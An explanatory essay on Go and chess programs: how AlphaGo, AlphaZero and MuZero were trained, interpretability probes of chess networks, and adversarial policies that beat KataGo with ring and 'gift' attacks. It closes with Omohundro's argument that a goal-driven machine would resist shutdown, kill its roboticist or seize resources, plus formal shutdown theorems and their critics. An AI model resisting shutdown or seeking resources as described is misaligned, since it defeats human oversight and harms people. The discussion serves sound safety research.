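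The value network learned to predict who would win when the improved policy network played against itself. When first trained on human games, it memorized their results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

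In testing, AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was stronger. Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably" because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while self-play training settles on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore searched with the weaker network and used the stronger one only to train the value network.

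AlphaGo's three training stages took three weeks, one day and one week on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 35,000 GPU-hours in total. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs, beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, though he won two of their five faster, informal games.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that this version had larger networks, had trained for several months, and ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks.

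AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, almost all of whom thought no human would have played it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later lost the game. According to Dean, citing a documentary about the match, Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but when he saw the move he decided, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

DeepMind's engineers examined the program and reported a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37. That figure came from the policy network that imitated people, so it estimates how likely strong players were to choose the move and doesn't measure whether the move was good.

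The selection rule explains how AlphaGo could still choose such a move. If this version kept the c = 5 that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, an untried move with P = 0.0001 would have a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations of the alternatives, and 0.5 after a million, so the search would reach it late. The first simulation through the move would then halve its bonus, so the search would simulate it many more times only if the results were good. Because AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, move 37 must have scored well repeatedly. The team could see from the records how well it scored and which continuation the program expected.

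But the records don't show why the positions after move 37 scored so well. A professional who had found the move could have said which stones it helped and what it was worth giving up for them. AlphaGo's value network produces one number from millions of weights, none of which has a label such as "influence" or "territory", and the fast playouts add only a count of wins and losses. The numbers would also look much the same for a mistake, because AlphaGo chooses bad moves by the same rule as move 37, after overrating the positions that follow. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Lee's 78th move in the fourth game led AlphaGo into a series of elementary errors, and it resigned.

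An engineer in the documentary calls AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees, because AlphaGo combines standard methods that students learn in an ordinary course. That description is fair to the design but doesn't cover what the networks had learned, so it doesn't contradict Lee's surprise.

### Self-play alone

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned without any human games. Its single network receives only the positions of the stones over the last few moves and the colour to play, and produces both the move probabilities and the value estimate. AlphaGo Zero uses the same selection rule as AlphaGo but has no fast playouts.

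The main change is that search became part of the training. The program starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The network then trains to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k × (sum of squared weights)

The first term shrinks as the network's estimate v gets closer to the actual result z. The second shrinks as its move probabilities p approach π, the share of simulations the search gave each move. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 and the search used 60% of its simulations on it, training raises that probability. The third term, with a small constant k, discourages large weights, which makes memorizing harder. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets.

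Like Samuel's checkers program, AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search, so it needs a safeguard against simply reinforcing its own evaluations. That safeguard is the actual result of each game, which the rules determine and the network can't alter.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games. Running on 4 TPUs, it then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, which used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had some human knowledge built in and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

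Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that people still supplied to AlphaGo Zero: the exact rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit a 19 by 19 grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. The program learned everything else in training, sometimes in ways that surprised the team. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, and the original AlphaGo had information about them built into its input, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than other parts of the game.

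AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, and trained a separate network for each (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). AlphaZero then played 100-game matches against leading programs.

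| Game | Training time | Self-play games | AlphaZero's match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins and 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's short training times still required a great deal of computing. It generated its games on 5,000 TPUs, so nine hours of chess training used about 45,000 chip-hours, which would have taken one chip about five years. The hardware in the chess match was also unequal, since AlphaZero played on 4 TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. Still, AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been far better at choosing which ones to examine.

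"General" in the paper's title refers to the method. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Without changes, it couldn't take in a Go board or output Go moves, because its input is a stack of 8 by 8 grids and its output is a list of 4,672 possible chess moves.

Programs of this type can now run on affordable consumer hardware. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, an open-source program running on four consumer graphics cards. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the other two. But Shin received a two-stone handicap, according to 羊城晚报, while Lee Sedol had no handicap against AlphaGo in 2016.

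### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules in three places: to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognize the end of the game. People wrote that part of the program, and anyone can check it. MuZero replaces all three uses with a model that it learns during training. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide this model into three functions:

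- h turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions, into a block of numbers, the hidden state.
- g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- f takes a hidden state, and returns move probabilities and a value estimate.

To consider a move and two replies, MuZero applies h once and g three times, and uses f to evaluate the hidden states along the way. The search otherwise works much as it does in AlphaZero. In training, the program runs the model through five consecutive moves of a real game and compares the model's predictions with the rewards, results and search recommendations at those points.

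Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero's network represent a position in any way that helps it predict rewards, values and good moves, so its hidden state need not resemble a board. People can set up any position from AlphaZero's search on a real board, but in MuZero's search the same position is a block of numbers without an assigned meaning. MuZero is therefore less transparent than AlphaZero, although its makers know its design equally well.

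MuZero's scope in Go is no wider. Its model is a world model in the full sense, but it covers only the game. All its training data come from Go positions and moves. The function g accepts only a move, so the program can't compute the consequences of anything else, such as someone unplugging the machine. Training also rewards the model only for predicting moves, values and rewards, not for keeping information that doesn't help with those predictions.

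MuZero learned without the rules in the sense that its search doesn't use them. But software that people wrote still ran the real games, supplied the legal moves in the current position, and determined who had won.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. For each board game, it used 16 TPUs for training and 1,000 for self-play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, using 40 TPUs for 12 hours on each. In these games, it received the last 32 screen images and chose among 18 joystick actions. It outscored the best earlier program in 42 of the games, and its median score was about 20 times the human level, with both measured as points above random play. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where a player must do a lot before earning any points. Unlike the programs in the last section, MuZero wasn't designed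 for games with hidden information, such as poker.

The method also works outside board games. The code that learned Go also learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man when its developers changed what it observed and which actions it could take. They hoped to apply it to real-world problems that have no exact simulator. A trained Go network stays limited to Go because of its data and what it is connected to, and the people who run the project choose both.

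### An inventory of the parts

People designed the structure of every part, and training set the weights inside the networks. The table separates what people designed from what training set, and lists what each part can refer to during a board game.

| Part | Written or trained? | Can it refer to anything beyond the board? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Written; inside MuZero's search, a trained model replaces them | No |
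| Objective: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Written | No |
| Input grids | Written | No; they hold positions and facts about them |
| Policy network | Weights trained | No; it outputs probabilities for moves |
| Value network | Weights trained | No; it outputs an estimate of the result |
| Fast playouts (AlphaGo) | Patterns written, weights trained on human games | No |
| Tree search and selection rule | Written; software tuned some constants | No |
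| MuZero's model | Weights trained | No; it accepts only game observations and moves |
| Clock and computer management | Written | Yes; it handles time and other machines |

The last row is an exception that a description of the search alone would leave out. AlphaGo's developers wrote code that gives most of its thinking time to the middle of the game. In the version that played Fan Hui, a master computer also sent positions over a network to many other machines and collected their results. The program as a whole therefore used resources outside the game, but the search could not choose among them because its only options were to place a stone or pass.

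## Does knowing how a program was built reveal how it will behave?

It is hard to argue that AlphaGo's successors are transparent, because their behaviour depends on millions of weights that no person set. To understand such programs, some researchers have looked inside trained chess networks for ideas that a chess player would recognise. Others have trained opponents to find positions in which a superhuman Go program plays badly.

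### Human concepts in a network that saw no human games

AlphaZero learned chess entirely from self-play, so it could have ended up with ideas that no person shares. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked this with probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a fact about a position from the numbers inside the network. Each of the 20 main layers in AlphaZero's chess network turns the position into 16,384 numbers, called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them:

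predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations. The weights w and the constant b are fitted statistically, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The formula has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer without relying on AlphaZero having done so, and its success would then not be evidence about AlphaZero.

McGrath and colleagues needed concepts that a computer could calculate for any position. They took some from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player has both bishops. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and, for graded concepts such as Stockfish's score, measured success on 30,000 others with

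r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an r² of 0. The probe for Stockfish's overall score, applied after ten layers, passed an r² of 0.75 once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Its r² was very low early in training, so the probe was detecting something AlphaZero had learned. Other probes detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network computes some of the opponent's options before the search begins.

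Some of the probe's largest mistakes had an understandable cause. It rated 12 positions as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore an imminent capture because its search follows exchanges to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network has to include the capture in its own evaluation.

These results are evidence against the idea that a self-taught network must be wholly alien, but they leave much of the network unexplained. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to predict from the activations. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it, or may use something else that usually occurs with it, and McGrath and colleagues say that their method finds correlations, not causes.

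### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Probes can find only ideas for which people already have a formula. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that people lack. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position and a clearly worse line from the same search. They then looked for a set of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that at every step

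v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the worse one. The weights v therefore pick out something that the preferred line has more of. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones and also helped a second AI system learn to choose AlphaZero's moves.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then attempted new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%.

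This is weak evidence that people can learn from the inside of a network. Each player saw 12 or 16 puzzles in each of the three phases, so the smallest improvement amounts to one extra puzzle. All four players went through the same phases, so there was no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. On one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching and missed it afterwards. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, says that the results "suggest" an improvement, whereas the 2023 version says that they "show" one.

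The new concepts also have no proper names. The journal version describes one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but adds that such labels oversimplify. Apparently, a grandmaster can learn the idea from examples, as chess students often do, without anyone being able to state it as a rule. An idea learned this way can help a chess player but would be hard to use in a safety check.

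### A correct calculation that the network overrides

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. Its network plays strongly even without search, with a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It might do this by recognising patterns, or training might have given it some way of looking ahead internally. Nobody designed the network to look ahead, so its makers could not tell from the design whether it does.

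Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so one square's activations can be altered at a time. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle, ran it again on a slightly altered position, and copied one square's activations from the second run into the first. If the network then gave the right move a much lower probability, its choice of move had depended on information stored at that square.

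The square where the player's following move would land mattered far more than it should have if the network evaluated only the current move. Tampering with that square in a middle layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, produced a drop from 50% to only about 37%. A probe could also identify the landing square of that future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

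*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer puzzles. Cruz found traces of the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. The network also appeared to evaluate more than one line of play, and which parts of it were involved varied considerably with the type of position.

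Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela's network got right, so their results don't show whether it always plays a forced checkmate that it has calculated. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at puzzles it got wrong. They fed the activations from each layer straight into the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output was a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles had solutions that ended in checkmate. By the same criteria, the network solved 23,601 puzzles.

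When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on these puzzles, the future moves were still present in the network and still affected its output, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network's final choice was a quiet move. They then shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously lost.

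The training objective wasn't the cause either. On these positions, the search that produces Leela's training targets spent an average of 93% of its simulations on the right move. The caution probably comes from ordinary games, where it is usually sound. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment solved 519 more but failed 129 that the network had solved without it. With enough search, the full program also recovers the lost moves.

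So a researcher could identify a real mechanism in the network, describe its effects correctly, and still predict the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues tested the cause in only one network and can't say exactly how the late layers override the earlier result, but they found a clear case where understanding one part of a network isn't enough to predict what the whole network will do.

Researchers have found similar fragments in general models. McGrath and colleagues mention grammatical structure in language models, and Jenner and colleagues cite work that partly recovered upcoming words. Sandmann and colleagues point to language models in which a correct answer appears in the middle layers and disappears later, in one study because the prompt contained false examples and in another because the model tended to agree with the user. Chess is easier to study because chess programs supply ready-made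 formulas for many concepts and can usually settle which move is best, while much of what people ask of a language model can't be checked this way. Leela's network is also only about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from their results, but none of this evidence suggests that general models are easier to read.

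### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo, the program that Shin Jinseo played in 2026, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. It has been public since 2019, and anyone can inspect its code, trained networks and intermediate versions from training. Professionals and enthusiasts use it to practise and to analyse games. Yet its openness and familiar design were not enough to expose a serious flaw.

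Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness in KataGo by training another program to beat it. This adversary started with random weights and played fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own side of the games. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could see the network's output for any position but had no access to the weights.

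The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, would pass while it was still behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The adversary then passed too and won 99.9% of the games. Its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version.

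The second adversary exploited KataGo's failure to defend stones that form a closed ring. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a closed ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo has plenty of time to rescue the ring, and a human player would see the danger, but KataGo plays elsewhere as if the stones were safe. For most of the game, its value network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

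Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The extra search helped KataGo, but not enough to make up for its network misjudging the positions.

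The adversary is weak at Go, and amateurs beat it because they don't leave a large ring of stones to die. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose. The original adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, without training against either.

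Wang and colleagues looked for the rings inside KataGo by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups in layer 26 diverged sharply. This is a promising clue to the cause of the weakness, but they knew which positions to compare only because the adversary had already exposed it.

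### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested that repair and two of their own. Go should be a good place to try such repairs, since the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner.

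To repair the weakness, Wu started a small share of KataGo's practice games, eventually a few tenths of a percent, from positions where rings had formed or were about to form. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024.

The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its results levelled off, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against almost every time, provided it had a modest amount of search.

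Wu had suggested that the fault might lie in KataGo's type of network, which first processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so might evaluate small groups correctly but fail on large ones. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that, with enough search, it played at the level of the top human professionals.

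| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
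| Nine-round arms race | The same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% shows, but none of them held against every newly trained adversary. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with a different outline or a different small group inside. People barely notice these differences and defend against all of them the same way. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen but did not learn the general point that a ring of stones can die.

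The "gift" attack was new. KataGo would needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it could capture one back. But Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position, and the adversary had arranged the stones so that this rule blocked the recapture. KataGo made this blunder even though it had trained under that rule and its developer had given it an input that marks which moves the rule forbids.

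Wu knew KataGo's design best, and his suggestion about the type of network was sensible, but the experiment counted against it. The transformer program lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against anything like it. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better, but they now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only opponents with the same blind spot gets little training in building ring traps or escaping them.

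There are reasons for more optimism. Training against any one fixed attack works well and takes little computing, so a large enough collection of attacks might cover the whole weakness. The obstacle was finding them, since training the adversaries in the arms race took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The tests also stop with the network of May 2024, and later versions may resist attacks better.

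### Surprise without disaster

KataGo shows that people can know how a game program works and still not foresee what it will do. Its code was public and its design was well known. Its makers could have predicted that it must have some weaknesses, since nobody can play Go perfectly, but not that it would fail to save a dying ring of stones that an amateur would save.

KataGo's openness did help in another way, by letting Wang and colleagues query its network millions of times and train against its earlier versions. They found the flaw by experimenting on the program's behaviour, which is slower and less certain than finding it in the design and depends on someone thinking to try it.

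The attacks exposed a failure of skill in KataGo, and nothing in that failure resembles a plan or a hidden aim. It led only to lost games of Go, because KataGo could do nothing except place a stone or pass. The attacks are therefore not evidence that Go programs are dangerous. Knowing how KataGo was built did not prevent the fault, but the program's limited scope contained the effects. Wang and colleagues note that a similar failure could be dire in an automated trading system or a self-driving car.

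A defender of the argument from transparency could point out that some game programs are much better understood than KataGo. The computed exploitability of Cepheus, a limit poker program, is low enough to rule out a weakness as large as KataGo's, even against adversaries nobody has trained yet. Nobody can do the same calculation for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions. An adversary's win rate against KataGo is only a lower bound on how often the program can be made to lose, so one adversary's failure is little evidence that another would fail too.

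The reply is correct about Cepheus, which shows that people can sometimes know with confidence how a program will perform. But that knowledge came from a calculation on the finished strategy, not from the design alone. DeepStack's developers knew their design just as well, yet they had only good test results to rely on for the version that played professionals. KataGo also had an excellent record until somebody trained an adversary against it.

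## Why does a chess program not resist being switched off?

The developers of the Go program KataGo did not foresee that it would let a ring of its stones be captured, yet nobody expects it to stop its owner from closing the program. This confidence needs a reason because, according to a well-known argument, a machine built only to win at chess would resist being switched off.

Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, and again in a talk in Memphis that March. Ron Arkin, who had spoken earlier about the ethics of military robots, had suggested that some listeners might be wishing for a talk about chess machines. Omohundro replied that "even chess robots have the potential to be harmful", according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

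### A robot that cares only about chess

Omohundro (2013) in *Rational agents have universal drives* gives the chess robot a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. In economics, a rational agent takes the action that leads to the highest number on average. This robot's utility function depends only on winning as many games as possible against good players.

The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If its roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in the function counts against murder. More computing power would improve its chess, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would even resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

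Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal here, which means the robot pursues it only because it helps achieve another goal. The argument does not depend on a survival instinct or emotions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that audience members had become red in the face disputing it. He allows exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

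The argument depends on three assumptions about the robot:

1. It represents its own shutdown, so it can predict that a person pulling a plug would end its play.
2. It has actions that change the chance of this happening.
3. It ranks outcomes in the world, such as how many games it will win in the coming years, and not only positions on a board.

Omohundro stated most of this himself. In his talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking actions in the world, and he assumed it has "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". He also considered a robot that records its number of wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. Omohundro's remedy was to define the goal by what should happen in the world. This removes the incentive to change the register,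 but it also supplies the third assumption, that the system's goal is about the world.

### The same choice with numbers

Suppose a player wins 90% of the games it finishes, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before the end, and an interrupted game doesn't count as a win. The player can block the switch, which always works but takes some attention away from the game and lowers its chance of winning from 90% to 89.1%.

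allow the switch: 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

block the switch: 1.00 × 0.891 = 0.891

A player that maximizes its chance of winning will block its off switch whenever blocking reduces that chance by less than the risk of being switched off does. Suppose the risk is 10%, and blocking removes it but forfeits 1% of games. A player that wins half its finished games would then win 49.5% of all games by blocking the switch and 45% by allowing it. The choice doesn't depend on how well the player plays, because its win rate in finished games multiplies both results.

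The result depends on how the player's objective treats interrupted games. If the objective counts only the share of finished games won, allowing the switch scores 90% and blocking it scores 89.1%, so the player should leave the switch alone. AlphaZero's training is closer to this version, because its network learns from the results of completed games and the simulated game doesn't include anyone switching off the computer.

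An ordinary chess engine doesn't resist being switched off because it can't represent shutdown or act to prevent it. Its only actions are legal moves, and its model contains only board positions. If there are 30 legal moves, it compares 30 values, and none of them is for blocking the switch. No position in its search represents a computer that has lost power, so the engine never chooses between resisting shutdown and accepting it.

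A chess engine's off switch is separate from the search that chooses its moves. Many engines exchange text commands with other software through a standard called the Universal Chess Interface. The version in *Computer Chess Club Archives* includes "stop", which requires the engine to end its calculation as soon as possible and report its best move, and "quit", which closes the program. Stefan's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* adds that an engine must be able to process input "even while thinking". People wrote the code that handles these commands, and the search does not determine whether the engine obeys them. A faulty engine might freeze and fail to respond to "quit", but that would be a bug, not an attempt to protect itself.

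### The search-space reply

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, makes this objection to Omohundro directly. It first denies that present AI systems have goals at all. People choose the algorithm and define the space of possibilities it searches, so the goal of winning is theirs. The post grants that it can be useful to talk as if a program had goals. Its main objection is that a chess algorithm's goals have meaning only within the search space for which people defined them. They don't apply to strategies in the outside world, so the post argues that it makes no sense to suppose the program would start using such strategies if it had enough computing power.

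The point about computing power is correct, and the selection step of a search program shows why:

chosen move = the legal move with the highest estimated value

More computing power improves the program's estimates by letting it examine more positions and follow them further, but it doesn't add anything to the list of moves. AlphaZero's chess network has a fixed set of outputs, and running it on more chips doesn't add to them. Even a program that had solved chess, and could correctly label every move as a win, draw or loss, would still have to pick one of the legal moves.

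One possible reason a chess program does not resist being switched off is that its search represents nothing beyond the board, so a barrier outside the game is not a problem it can try to solve. Omohundro argued in his talk that if engineers tried to stop a machine from improving itself, for example by denying it access to its own code, it would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". That may be true of a machine that can represent what lies beyond the barrier and would gain by reaching it.

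Researchers with more computing power may use it to train a different system, with broader data and more kinds of action, and that system might be able to represent its own shutdown. This ability would come from the new data and actions, since running the old chess program on a larger computer would not produce it.

The Utrecht post concedes that an algorithm with a wider search space could find the strategies that Omohundro describes. If people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it says, they shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. The author thinks this example assumes what it is meant to show, because someone has to add the dangerous actions first. That is a good defence of chess engines, but it gives no reassurance about systems whose makers deliberately add such actions to make them useful.

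### What the mathematics adds

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into theorems. They imagine a universe made of separate regions, in each of which an agent can act. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

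Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if every final state of that region gets the same score. It always follows a strategy with the highest possible total score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every best strategy for an agent involves acting in a region it is indifferent to if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to collect resources there without using more than it gains, and those resources must allow a better result elsewhere than it could get without them. The conclusion still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

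Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent in a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1, and it scores a point for each 1 in certain regions. Suppose a region that counts toward its score contains two 0s. If the agent uses only that region, it can destroy one 0 and change the other, for a score of 1. If it instead destroys two bits in a region that doesn't count, it can change both 0s and score 2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask readers to imagine that people live in the region where the agent destroyed those bits.

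A chess engine meets one condition of this theorem, since its score doesn't depend on anything off the board. But it has no action that collects resources off the board, so the theorem implies nothing about what it will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also admit that a perfect maximizer, which they assume, would have to be more or less omniscient. And because their agent is outside the universe it acts on, they can represent its death only crudely, for instance as a state after which its actions have no effect. Their result therefore supports Omohundro's claim about resources better than his claim about shutdown.

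In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that under six conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Most of the conditions are modest. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of an outcome it likes better. It must also be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, as long as everything else turns out the same.

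Thornley's second theorem shows a difficulty in building an agent that doesn't care whether it is on or off. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, between two lives of the same length, prefers the one with more facts. It could find between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, which makes 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If its preferences are consistent and it can compare every pair, it can be neutral about at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and so may have a reason to interfere with the button. A third theorem shows that even minimally patient agents will sometimes accept a worse result now to influence the button later, as the player in the example did when it gave up 1% of its chance of winning.

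Thornley thinks the shutdown problem is hard, but uses MuZero as an example of a system that doesn't have it. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't stop them. So, to simplify slightly, whether it shuts down depends only on what people want.

### Objections to the wider argument

Other critics accept that a machine could represent its shutdown but doubt that it would resist. Omohundro's robot is defined as having only one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can help an agent achieve a goal without the agent pursuing it. Money would help most people with many of their goals, but few of them rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might likewise give up some chess to avoid hurting anyone. The robot is therefore a poor guide to such systems, though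 this doesn't refute the argument about the robot itself.

An attempt to switch a machine off may also carry information. *The Off-Switch Game* finds that a robot able to disable its own switch has an incentive to do so if it takes its reward function for granted. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a machine that cares about what people want could treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would be harmful. The player in the numerical example has no such reason to stop, because an attempt to switch it off is not evidence about who is winning.

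Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about systems whose training leaves their goals partly open. They assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, another can be made by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the system can keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well, but a sufficiently patient system following it will stay on. If there are many such states, most of the possible functions will lead such a system to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that real systems generalize, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never met one in training. This is a persuasive objection to the assumption of equal likelihood. In any case, the theorem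 does not apply to chess engines, because it requires shutting down to be one of the system's options, and a chess engine has no such option.

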